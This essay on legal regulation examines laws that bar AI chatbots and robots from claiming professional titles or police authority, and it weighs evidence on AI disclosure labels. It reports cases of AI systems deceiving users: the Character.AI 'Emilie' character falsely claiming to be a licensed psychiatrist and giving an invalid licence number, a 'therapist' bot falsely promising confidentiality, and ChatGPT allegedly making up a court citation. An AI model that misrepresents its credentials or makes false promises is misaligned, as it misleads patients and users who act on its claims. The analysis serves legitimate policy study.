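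Florida's rule on vehicles, in § 843.085 of its statutes, comes closest to covering the patrol-car paint. It prohibits unauthorised vehicles with police words, markings or insignia that could deceive a reasonable person into thinking that a law enforcement agency had authorised them. The rule would cover the copied badge on a private guard's car. Whether it would cover the same badge on the robot depends on whether a court considers a machine that drives around a car park a "motor vehicle". Plain black-and-white paint would be harder to bring under the rule, even on a car, because the rule concerns markings that officially identify police vehicles.

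California's rule on uniform patches has a similar problem, because robots don't wear uniforms. Legislators could fix both problems with a short amendment that extends the vehicle rule to any robot a security company operates in public and requires "private security" in large letters on its body. The company would know in advance what it had to do. Enforcement would also be simpler, since an inspector could check for the letters and, if they were missing, take the matter up with the company that holds the licence.

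Such a rule would still allow a robot to look official. It could have a generic uniform like the one in Bushman's 1988 experiment, with the required words on it, and some people would probably notice the uniform before the words.

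## Which professional titles are AI systems already forbidden to use?

In Oregon, an AI system may not use any of eight nursing titles, including "registered nurse" and its abbreviation, "RN". In California, developers and deployers may not let an AI system use words that falsely imply a licence to practise a health care profession. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026. A state with no such law can try to apply a licensing law written with people in mind, as Pennsylvania is doing in Emilie's case.

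These rules restrict the professional titles a chatbot may claim. Other rules reserve certain work for licence holders, such as diagnosing an illness or drafting someone else's lawsuit. A chatbot can do that work without claiming any title, and New York legislators are considering a bill that would make companies pay for the harm it causes.

| Law | What it forbids | Who must obey it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
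| Oregon, HB 2748 | To "use any of" eight nursing titles | A "nonhuman entity" | In force |
| California, AB 489 | Terms that "indicate or imply" a health care licence | Anyone who "develops or deploys" the AI system | In force |
| Pennsylvania, Medical Practice Act | To practise medicine, or "hold forth as authorized" to do so | Anyone except a medical doctor | In force, but untested on chatbots |
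| New York, S7263 (March 2026 text) | To let a chatbot give a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | The chatbot's "proprietor" | Bill in a Senate committee |

### Oregon's eight nursing titles

Oregon has the simplest rule. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using a list of titles including nurse practitioner (NP), registered nurse (RN) and certified nursing assistant (CNA), or their abbreviations. A violation doesn't require proof that a patient believed the claim or that a company wanted anyone to believe it. A chatbot with "RN" after its name breaks the rule even if a disclaimer appears underneath.

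Legislators narrowed the ban before passing it. The original bill covered "nurse" and similar titles, but in May 2025 the Senate replaced that wording with the list. The House agreed, and the governor signed the bill on 24 June, according to Open States' record of the bill, *HB 2748* (2025).

As a result, HB 2748 allows a chatbot to call itself "Nurse Nancy" but not "Nancy, RN". This seems backwards for protecting patients, because everyone knows what a nurse is, while many people could not say how an RN differs from an LPN (a licensed practical nurse). The word "nurse" conveys authority rather like the generic uniform in Bushman's 1988 experiment. Other parts of Oregon's nursing law may restrict its use.

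The law also leaves unclear who would be liable for a breach. The ban applies to the nonhuman entity, and nobody can fine a chatbot. The new section does not mention developers or deployers, although a court might decide that the company behind the chatbot is itself a nonhuman entity using the title, since a corporation isn't human either. The section also sets no penalty, so the state would have to find one elsewhere in its nursing law.

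### California's ban on implying a licence

California law already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use certain words and letters that imply a right to practise medicine, dentistry or another health care profession. California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) makes those bans enforceable against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the same terms in its "advertising or functionality".

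Advertising would include an app-store page that promises a licensed doctor. Functionality presumably includes a chatbot's messages to users, so a false claim generated mid-conversation could count as much as one in the marketing. That would avoid much of the argument about who was to blame for Emilie, because under California's rule it would matter only that the system used the forbidden terms and that Character.AI developed or deployed it.

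A separate provision forbids wording that implies a licensed "natural person" is providing the care or advice. A chatbot that poses as a human doctor would violate both this provision and the older bans. A chatbot that described itself as an AI with a medical licence would not claim to be a natural person, but it would still imply that it had a licence.

In California, each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so violations could add up quickly for a popular chatbot. The character Emilie had about 45,500 interactions with users by 17 April 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State. If a character had that many interactions in California and used a forbidden title once in every hundred, the company would have committed 455 violations.

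The state's licensing boards enforce the law, each for its own profession. They can ask a court for an injunction or restraining order and use any other powers they already have. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* mentions cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline. Discipline can mean losing a licence, so it is a serious threat to psychologists but not to software companies, which don't hold one. In one passage, the board describes the new violation as applying to people and entities "regulated by the Board", which would exclude most AI companies, but the statute contains no such limit.

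In another respect, the board reads the law broadly, taking the ban to include "clinical terminology" that could make consumers believe they are dealing with a licensed psychologist. That reading is defensible because the statute covers any "term, letter, or phrase" that creates that impression. But a chatbot can hardly explain depression without clinical terms, so if using them were enough to break the law, the ban on titles would in effect restrict advice as well.

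AB 489 covers only health care. A chatbot that falsely claimed to be a member of the California bar would fall outside it.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company that operates Character.AI, under the Medical Practice Act rather than an AI law. *No AI Law, No Problem*, a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris, points out that the act is decades old.

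The investigator, William King, opened a free account in Harrisburg with his government email address. He created a character to talk with the others, searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie from many characters.

When Emilie offered to book an assessment, King asked whether it could assess him itself to see if medication might help with his depression. "Well technically, I could," it replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It said it had studied medicine at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was fully registered as a psychiatrist with Britain's medical regulator. When King asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and had done "a stint in Philadelphia", then gave the invalid number.

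King's questions invited these answers, but they were also sensible questions for a patient to ask before discussing medication with a stranger.

The Medical Practice Act forbids anyone except a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or claim authority to practise it, whether by using a title or in any other way. The state relies on Emilie's title and licence number, and treats each as unauthorised practice in itself. When the case began, an Associated Press report, *Pa. sues AI company over medical chatbots* (Lewistown Sentinel, 2026), suggested that the court might have to consider whether AI can practise medicine or merely repeats what is on the internet. The court may not need to decide that difficult question if a false claim of authority is enough to violate the Act.

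They do need to decide who made the claim. The state accuses the company of "allowing" a character to hold itself out as a licensed doctor, but the provisions it quotes forbid people to make such claims and do not expressly forbid letting others make them. Character Technologies could argue that the user who wrote "Doctor of psychiatry" made the claim, if anyone did. The licence number is probably better evidence for the state, because the company's own model seems to have produced it.

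The company may never have intended Emilie to give a licence number, but its intent matters less here than under the federal impersonation law, which requires knowledge, because the provisions Pennsylvania quotes do not mention a state of mind. The state is also asking the court to stop the conduct rather than punish anyone, and a company can be responsible for stopping conduct it never intended. Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued.

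Character.AI declined to comment on the lawsuit but pointed to its disclaimers, which say that the characters are fictional and tell users not to rely on them for professional advice (Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*). In court, the company could argue that nobody claims a real licence when everyone knows the conversation is fiction. That argument's weakness is that King asked a factual question about a licence and received an answer that contradicted the disclaimer.

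By early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling on the state's claims. Character Technologies had filed on 12 October for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure for selling or reorganising a company under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court in a notice what conditions any buyer should meet. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), these include removing characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or attorneys. This condition covers more professions than Pennsylvania's lawsuit, which concerns only medicine, but the notice merely reserved the states' right to object to a sale.

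The attorneys general also described a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist when two consumer groups tested it. It told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the assets for sale in the company's bankruptcy included users' private conversations. People expect confidentiality as well as skill from a therapist, so a false title can lead them to disclose things they would not tell a software company.

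An investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform and its AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. A sale on those terms should not entitle the buyer to break the Medical Practice Act in future. But Pennsylvania has asked for an order against Character Technologies, so the state may have to take the new owner to court if characters like Emilie stay online.

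### Doing the work without the title

Emilie's case centred on a false title, but a company can be sued even if its chatbot never claims one. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in federal court in Illinois, an insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence because of what ChatGPT did for one of the insurer's customers.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's allegations. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim. When she asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it, he told her the release she had signed made this impossible. She gave their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and the answer was yes. She fired her lawyers, tried to reopen the case with ChatGPT's help and ended up with two lawsuits and more than 60 filings. Nippon says ChatGPT wrote all of the filings and made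 up one citation.

Nothing in Kalish's account suggests that ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer. If it didn't, banning it from using the title "attorney" or implying that it held a licence would not have prevented the filings. Title laws protect people who might believe the title. Here, the party claiming harm is Dela Torre's opponent, which had to deal with the filings regardless of what Dela Torre believed about ChatGPT.

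Kalish argues that the case would be "open-and-shut" if a friend had done the same work for Dela Torre. People may represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend may not act as their lawyer. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that helps people who have no lawyer and cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Nippon answers that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, as shown by how the company trained the model.

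OpenAI can consistently praise ChatGPT's legal help and describe it as a program that predicts words, because a tool can be useful without knowing anything. Kalish thinks the two claims conflict and that OpenAI wants the benefit of both. OpenAI's difficulty is instead that the more useful the help was, the more it looks like legal work, and a ban on unlicensed practice restricts who may do that work.

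The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and even a clear ruling may not settle the matter. Nippon sued under a law from the 1800s that bars unlicensed persons from practising. It did not use a 1917 Illinois law against corporations providing legal services, which Kalish considers the more obvious fit. If Nippon loses, another plaintiff could still sue under the 1917 law.

The same distinction applies in medicine. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit by a man who says inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. If he is right, the advice harmed him, and it could have done so whatever ChatGPT called itself.

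Some states have therefore gone beyond titles, at least for mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A company cannot comply with a ban on therapy just by renaming its chatbot. Meta's "therapist" chatbots, for example, stopped claiming to be licensed but still offered users a space to talk. That change might satisfy a rule against false credentials, but not a ban on therapy if the conversations counted as therapy.

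The main difficulty with banning AI systems from providing therapy is deciding what counts as therapy. According to the company, Replika's users come to talk through what is happening in their lives, which people do with therapists but also with friends and hairdressers. An official can find a forbidden title by searching for the word, but would have to read a conversation to decide whether it was therapy.

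### New York's bill on harmful advice

New York's bill combines the two approaches in a way its critics find confusing. The March 2026 text would make a chatbot's proprietor liable for letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlawful practice if a person gave it. But the bill's title refers to chatbots "impersonating certain licensed professionals", which sounds like a rule about false titles.

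Oliver Roberts, a law lecturer who also runs an AI company, analysed that text in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). A user who suffered a loss could sue for actual damages, and for lawyers' fees if the violation was wilful. The user would not have to show that the chatbot had claimed a licence or hidden that it was an AI, and telling users that it was not human would be no defence.

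Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, describes it differently. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026), she argues that pretending to have a licence is already a crime for people, and that "the same standard" should apply when chatbots invent one. Users could still ask questions and get general information and advice, as long as the chatbot did not present it "as a licensed professional".

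This answers the worry about losing useful information only if the bill contains that condition, and Roberts could not find it in the March text. He argues that companies would disable anything close to legal help to avoid lawsuits. People who represent themselves in court would lose the most, because many cannot afford a lawyer, while lawyers might gain from less competition.

Many people seem to use this help. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. That is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the advice is good, and Dela Torre's case is a warning that it may not be. But Dela Torre had a lawyer and, if Nippon's account is accurate, replaced good advice with bad. Many others would have to choose between a chatbot and no advice, and banning imperfect help could easily harm them more than the help itself would.

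Roberts's other main objection is vagueness. The March text does not define "substantive" or explain what it means to "permit" an answer. A company might be liable for every answer its model gives, or only for those it knew about or could have prevented. The difference matters a great deal for false licence numbers, because Spotlight PA's tests of several role-play services suggest that a model can make them up without anyone at the company asking it to.

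Roberts also objects that courts would have to imagine the chatbot as a person and decide whether that person would have broken the licensing law. He calls this unworkable, which seems too strong, because courts already decide under federal law whether an act would have been a crime if the person who caused it had done it directly. Comparing the chatbot to a person also limits the bill, because a person may explain in general terms how small-claims courts work without practising law. The boundary between general information and legal advice is as blurred for people as it is for chatbots.

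The March text's definition of "proprietor" also leaves out developers that license their technology to other companies. If a small firm built a legal chatbot on a large developer's model, the small firm would be liable, even though the developer trained the model and controlled many of its safeguards. OpenAI would presumably still be the proprietor of ChatGPT, since it runs ChatGPT itself. California's "develops or deploys" wording covers both the small firm and the developer.

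In place of S7263, Roberts proposes a narrow law against chatbots that falsely claim a licence or review by a human professional, or that use protected titles misleadingly. This is close to the rule Gonzalez describes. Either rule would make Emilie's claims unlawful, and Roberts and Gonzalez both say people should be able to ask a chatbot about the law. The dispute is mostly about whether the text of S7263 achieves this.

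Senators amended the bill on 26 May, after both writers had discussed it. The amended version, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), has a new definition of "covered profession" that identifies professions by their licensing laws. This clarifies which professionals the bill covers, but it does not by itself settle which answers count as practising a profession.

The bill reached the final stage before a Senate vote in May 2025 and again in March 2026, but both times it went back to the Rules Committee in June. The latest action listed in *NY S07263* (2025), on the legislative tracker LegiScan, is the second return, on 5 June 2026. On 1 June, a matching bill in the other chamber, the Assembly, reached the final stage before a vote. Both bills belong to the 2025–2026 session, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if they do not pass by the end of 2026.

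### Should a supervised "AI nurse" be allowed?

Emilie is an easy case for any rule on titles, because its claim was false and could have misled a patient. A hospital that uses a title openly is a harder case. Suppose a hospital in Oregon has an AI system that calls patients after surgery to ask about pain and go through their medication instructions. Every call would begin with a notice that the caller is a machine, and a registered nurse would read each transcript the same day and call the patient if anything looked wrong. The hospital would also have confirmed that its patients understand all this.

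The hospital can call the system an "AI nurse" without breaking HB 2748, because the Senate removed the plain word "nurse". Calling it an "AI registered nurse" or "AI RN" would break HB 2748 even though patients know they are talking to an AI system, so in this case the ban goes further than a rule against deception should.

Read literally, a ban on using the title could also stop the system from truthfully telling a patient that "a registered nurse will call you back". A court would surely take the ban to mean that an AI system may not apply the title to itself, but the legislators could have said so in the text.

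Under California's law, the result would depend more on what patients understood. "AI nurse" doesn't imply that a human is providing the care. The hospital could still be breaking the law if the state's nursing laws treat "nurse" as a claim to a licence, since AB 489 would then extend the ban on unlicensed use of the title to the AI system. "AI RN" would be riskier because "RN" normally means that a particular person has a licence.

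There are still good reasons to ban AI systems from using "RN" outright. A supervising nurse's licence does not extend to the software. As long as no nursing board licenses machines, the letters cannot be accurate for one, however well a hospital explains them. They are also useful to patients only because everyone who displays them has passed the same checks. If some RNs were machines, patients would have to ask what the letters meant each time, and some hospitals would explain them badly.

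A flat ban is also easier to apply. An official would need evidence of what patients believed to show that a title misled them, and researchers have barely begun to study how titles on chatbots affect people. Under Oregon's rule, the official only has to check whether the letters appear. The hospital loses little, because it can call the system "the nursing team's AI assistant" and still name the nurse who supervises it.

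The argument is much weaker for the plain word "nurse", which describes a kind of work as well as a licensed profession. Banning the word would have stopped "Nurse Nancy" from misleading people, but it would also have kept the hospital from using the clearest short description of what its system does. A ban on only misleading uses could block the name and still allow the description, but it would lead to more disputes over what counts as misleading.

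The case for a flat ban on "RN" would also change if a nursing board began licensing AI systems for particular tasks. The title could then be accurate, and a regulator could withdraw it, but Oregon's legislators would have to amend the law before a hospital could use the title for an AI system.

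## Is it enough to tell people that they are dealing with an AI?

Telling people that a chatbot is an AI is rarely enough if it also displays a false authority marker, because they can know this and still believe that it has the licence or power the marker implies. Users may know that Emilie is software, and shoppers can see that the car-park robot is a machine, but neither may realise that the markers are false. In several experiments, labelling a message or chatbot as AI had little or no effect. Telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them did have an effect, but current disclosure laws mostly require only that people be told they are dealing with an AI.

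### What the laws require

The European Union, California and China already require disclosures that tell people they are dealing with a machine. Oregon will follow on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*.

The EU's rule, Article 50(1) of its AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to follow it. The American rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026). The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) set out which services need visible labels, and its *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) specify their form.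 Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains newer Chinese rules on AI companions.

| Rule | Trigger | Wording or form | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | An AI system is meant to interact directly with people | Any clear notice that they are interacting with an AI system | Obvious cases and some crime-fighting systems |
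| California, SB 243 | A companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human | A conspicuous notice that it is "artificially generated and not human" | Customer service and business bots, some game characters and smart speakers |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | A reasonable person would believe that an AI companion is a person | A conspicuous notice of "artificially generated output and not a natural person" | Much the same as California's, plus education, financial services and patient care in a facility |
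| China, general labelling rules | A service, such as a chatbot that simulates a person, might confuse or mislead the public | A conspicuous label in text, sound or images | Users may request unlabelled output if they accept responsibility for labelling it |
| China, companion rules | A service imitates a human personality for continuing emotional interaction | Effective notice that users are dealing with AI and not a person | Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, if they involve no such interaction |

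The EU rule covers the widest range of machines, including humanoid robots. It applies to whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. They can choose how to inform people, but under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant" or stating that it "uses LLMs" (large language models). The guidelines give "You are interacting with an AI system" as an example of suitable wording.

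One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including health, legal and financial advice. A system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. Companies that violate Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The firm adds that companies had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of existing systems, but that this extension did not apply to the notice for users.

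The California and Oregon laws cover only companion chatbots, and both depend on whether a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that California's law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies may want to tell users they are talking to an AI anyway. A service whose adult users all know that its characters are artificial may not have to give them any notice, whatever titles the characters use.

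Legislators in both states considered stronger rules. An earlier version of SB 243, described by the California State Assembly, would have required a notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that. The final law requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors. Oregon's bill, as first introduced in the Legislative Assembly, would have required a notice before every response, but the final law does not. In either state, an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

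Chinese regulators also dropped a requirement that AI companion services regularly remind people they are using AI. The draft rules would have required this reminder at login and every two hours after that, according to Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone for Global AI*. Under the final rules, services must remind people every two hours how long they have been using the service, but must show a pop-up about AI only when a user shows signs of excessive dependence.

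The exceptions for customer service matter because most of the cases in *RealityTest* in which people were unsure whether they were dealing with a machine involved customer service. The two American laws do not apply to a bank's chatbot that only does customer service, even though it may display the bank's name and logo while asking for personal details.

### What a notice leaves unsaid

If every chat with Emilie began with "You are interacting with an AI system" and the invalid licence number appeared directly underneath, many readers would see no contradiction. They may not know whether a medical board can license software, and could conclude that this AI system has a licence.

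Other laws, such as California's AB 489, may still forbid the number. The Commission points out that EU consumer law bans misleading claims about the main characteristics of a service, whether or not users know they are dealing with AI. These laws apply because the number is false, and the notice does not correct it.

Under the EU rule, a robot that looks like a machine may not need a notice, because the Commission says visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that something is a machine. The car-park robot might qualify for this exception, although the Commission reads it narrowly and expects companies to consider children and other vulnerable people who may encounter a system in public. Even with a notice, shoppers would learn only what they could already see.

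A humanoid traffic robot like the one in Longgang, which looks human from a distance, would be more likely to need a notice under the EU rule. But if the notice were text on the robot's chest, a driver might see the uniform and obey the arm signal before getting close enough to read the text.

The exception for crime-fighting covers systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The Commission's example is an AI undercover agent. The exception probably wouldn't cover a robot that only directs traffic. Police chatbots that take crime reports from the public must still disclose that they are AI. But Article 50(1) does not address whether such a chatbot may display a police badge, or whether the badge is genuine.

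### Three disclosures for the same chatbot

Imagine that a health insurer called Larkfield runs a chatbot named "Dr Lane" on its website. Customers might need to know that Dr Lane is a machine, that it has no medical licence, and that an insurer is behind it. Each fact needs its own sentence:

| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Machine status | "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person." |
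| Authority | "This system has no medical licence, and no doctor checks its answers." |
| Operator | "Larkfield Health Insurance runs this system and is responsible for what it tells you." |

Only the authority disclosure contradicts the title "Dr". The operator disclosure helps because Larkfield may save money if fewer customers see a specialist, and a customer whom Dr Lane advises to wait a few weeks would want to know that.

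All the laws in the earlier table are about whether people know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission also expects AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, to disclose whom they are acting for. That is close to disclosing who operates the system, but a chatbot that only answers questions might not count as an agent.

None of these laws requires Dr Lane to tell an adult that it has no licence. Oregon's law comes closest. If a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop its AI companion from misrepresenting its "identity, capabilities or training data". A false licence number could well count as such a misrepresentation. There seems to be little reason to limit this protection to minors.

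Chatbots do not reliably disclose that they are unqualified to give medical advice. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 chatbot answers to questions about mental health. It found that 85% recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. The disclaimer appeared in 14% of answers to patients and caregivers and 6% of answers to clinicians, and 21 models included it less than 2% of the time. Advice to see a professional is useful, but it does not show that the chatbot is unqualified, since one posing as a general practitioner could also recommend a specialist.

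On the car-park robot, the words "private security" would be an operator disclosure, and an authority disclosure would add that the robot has no police powers. The Hangzhou robots' police caps are accurate, but a rider may not know that the robots can report people but cannot arrest them, which a different authority disclosure could make clear. Disclosures about authority and operators can therefore help with accurate markers as well as false ones.

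### Do AI labels change how people respond?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

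This result is a problem for both sides of the debate, because the AI label did not make people more cautious and attributing the message to a human expert did not make it more persuasive. But "policy expert" is a weaker claim than "licensed doctor", and readers could judge a policy argument for themselves more easily than a diagnosis.

Other experiments have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. That experiment measured how persuasive people found the arguments, while the study of 1,601 Americans measured whether people's views changed. People may rate an AI's argument as less persuasive and still move towards its conclusion.

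The survey also covers an experiment in which people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source. Labelling the sources removed the model's advantage. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can affect whether people take advice. However, the labels identified the lawyer as well as the AI, so the lawyer's title may explain part of the change. If so, the experiment suggests that a chatbot could gain trust by calling itself a lawyer.

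An experiment with vaccine messages has a similar problem. People liked AI-written messages less when the label named an AI as the source than when it named a human authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they may have distrusted the AI, trusted the human authority, or both.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two kinds of notice shown to people before they discussed policy issues with a chatbot. An AI label was shown to 494 people, and 497 saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them. The 509 people in the control group saw no label. The disclosure of intent reduced persuasion.

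The AI label gave people little new information, since 98% of the control group already knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Telling people about the chatbot's intent gave them a reason to examine its arguments. A disclosure about a chatbot's authority might work similarly, because users may not know whether it has a licence. But the experiment did not test that, and none of these studies measured whether people obeyed an order.

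### Placement, repetition and long conversations

The evidence on where to put a notice is weak. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages about finance, medicine and AI, producing 378 sets of ratings. Some passages had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. People rated each disclaimer's influence on a five-point scale. The averages ranged only from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement did not significantly affect them.

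But 3.12 was the average for passages that had no disclaimer. People apparently rated the influence of something they hadn't seen, which makes the measure hard to trust. The disclaimer's wording also changed only with the subject, so the study could not test whether a blunter warning would work better. Phrases such as "experts recommend" did not raise trust, although most participants were highly educated and may have recognised the technique.

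In Todkar's survey, some participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said that it increased their confidence in the information. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that the EU's disclosure rule could likewise deepen users' trust in therapy chatbots. Users can know that a chatbot is not human and still form a close relationship with it, as some Replika users have. It is plausible that disclosure increases trust, but Todkar's survey is too small to show how often it does.

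The *Meaningful Transparency* experiment gives better evidence that people notice a label shown before a single chat. At the end of the survey, 97.8% of those who had seen the AI label remembered it, as did 79.1% of those who had seen the disclosure of intent. But 29.5% of the control group, who had seen no AI label, also said they remembered one. A company therefore cannot prove that its notice works by asking users whether they remember it.

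Nobody seems to have tested how quickly the effect of a notice fades during a long conversation, or whether repeating it helps. The Commission warns that people may overlook notices they see too often, yet it expects reminders in sensitive settings. Both concerns are reasonable, but there is no experimental basis for repeating a notice every three hours rather than every two hours or every 20 minutes. A short chat about chest pain could end long before the first reminder. It would make more sense to repeat the authority disclosure whenever a user asks for a diagnosis or about the chatbot's qualifications.

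### Can a notice make a persona safe?

The best argument for relying on disclosure is that it still allows useful personas. A medical student may want to practise on a simulated consultant, and a nervous patient may want to rehearse questions for a psychiatrist. A ban on titles could prevent both, while a notice would barely interfere with either. People also mostly notice and believe AI labels, as they must before disclosure can work.

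The opposing view is that a strong marker of authority can outweigh a small notice. The experiments on uniforms and telephone orders make this plausible, since many people complied without checking whether the person had any authority. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, people often judged a medical chatbot by whether it talked like their own doctors, and some saw little value in advice without a prescription. A notice that the chatbot is an AI would not change those expectations.

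Personas can affect judgement even without an authority marker. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), Indian community health workers judged advice from chatbots with different personas. In the clearer cases, they trusted 90% of the wrong advice from a chatbot that acted as a friend, significantly more than from a neutral one. This suggests a persona can make people less careful, but it does not support banning titles in particular, because a friend has no office or licence.

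No experiment appears to have tested an authority marker together with a notice, so nobody knows how often the marker would sway people despite the notice. Researchers could find out by comparing how people respond to advice from "Dr Lane" and from plain "Lane", and also showing some of them one of the three sentences. If more people still followed the advice from "Dr Lane" when the authority disclosure was present, the disclosure would not be enough.

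The evidence so far favours critics of notices that tell people they are dealing with an AI, but not the stronger claim that no notice can work. These notices do little to protect people from an AI that falsely presents itself as licensed if they already know it is an AI. Telling users that the AI lacks the authority it displays is more promising, and may be all they need in an obvious role-play. In the United States, however, a law requiring companies to disclose this could face a free-speech challenge.

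Disclosure makes less sense as a remedy for a false credential in a service that people use for real advice. A company that has to print "This system has no medical licence" beside a licence number would do better to remove the number. An accurate marker does not contradict the disclosure. For example, a robot can wear a police cap above a sign that explains what the police allow it to do.

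## Would free-speech law allow a ban?

American free-speech law would probably let a state ban AI systems from falsely telling consumers that they hold a professional licence. It would probably also allow a ban on police markings on private robots, if the ban left room for films and satire. A ban on AI systems portraying any fictional doctor would almost certainly fail. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects some lies and nearly all fiction, so whether a ban survives depends heavily on its wording.

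American courts usually apply their toughest test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, a milder test, a law must further an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

### The man who lied about a medal

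In 2007 Xavier Alvarez introduced himself at a California water board meeting as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Both claims were false, and the Stolen Valor Act made it a crime to lie about receiving the medal. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine Supreme Court justices found that the Act violated the First Amendment.

Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. Governments may punish fraud, defamation and perjury, but those lies cause harm beyond being false. Alvarez seems to have wanted respect, and he gained no money or job from the lie. Punishing him, Kennedy argued, would let the government "compile a list of subjects about which false statements are punishable". Public ridicule had already countered the lie, and an online register of medal winners could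 expose similar lies.

Justice Breyer, writing for himself and Justice Kagan, applied intermediate scrutiny because the lie concerned an easily verifiable fact. He thought Congress could write a narrower law aimed at lies likely to cause harm. Congress did so the next year, limiting the crime to people who lie to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez (2012)* (2009, since updated).

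Both opinions treated impersonating an official differently. Kennedy wrote that laws such as § 912, the federal ban on posing as a federal officer, protect the integrity of government processes. Breyer noted that these laws typically punish acts of impersonation and may require proof that someone was deceived into doing something. Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions under § 912, including that of Jeremy Wade, the fake drug agent.

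Emilie's licence number, like Alvarez's medal, is a credential that anyone can check, and Pennsylvania already has the kind of register that Kennedy recommended. But Alvarez lied in public, where reporters and a fellow board member could expose him. When a chatbot invents a licence in a private conversation, nobody else is there to contradict it. A patient who believes the claim may also act on bad medical advice, while the people who believed Alvarez lost very little.

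### Uniforms on stage and in the street

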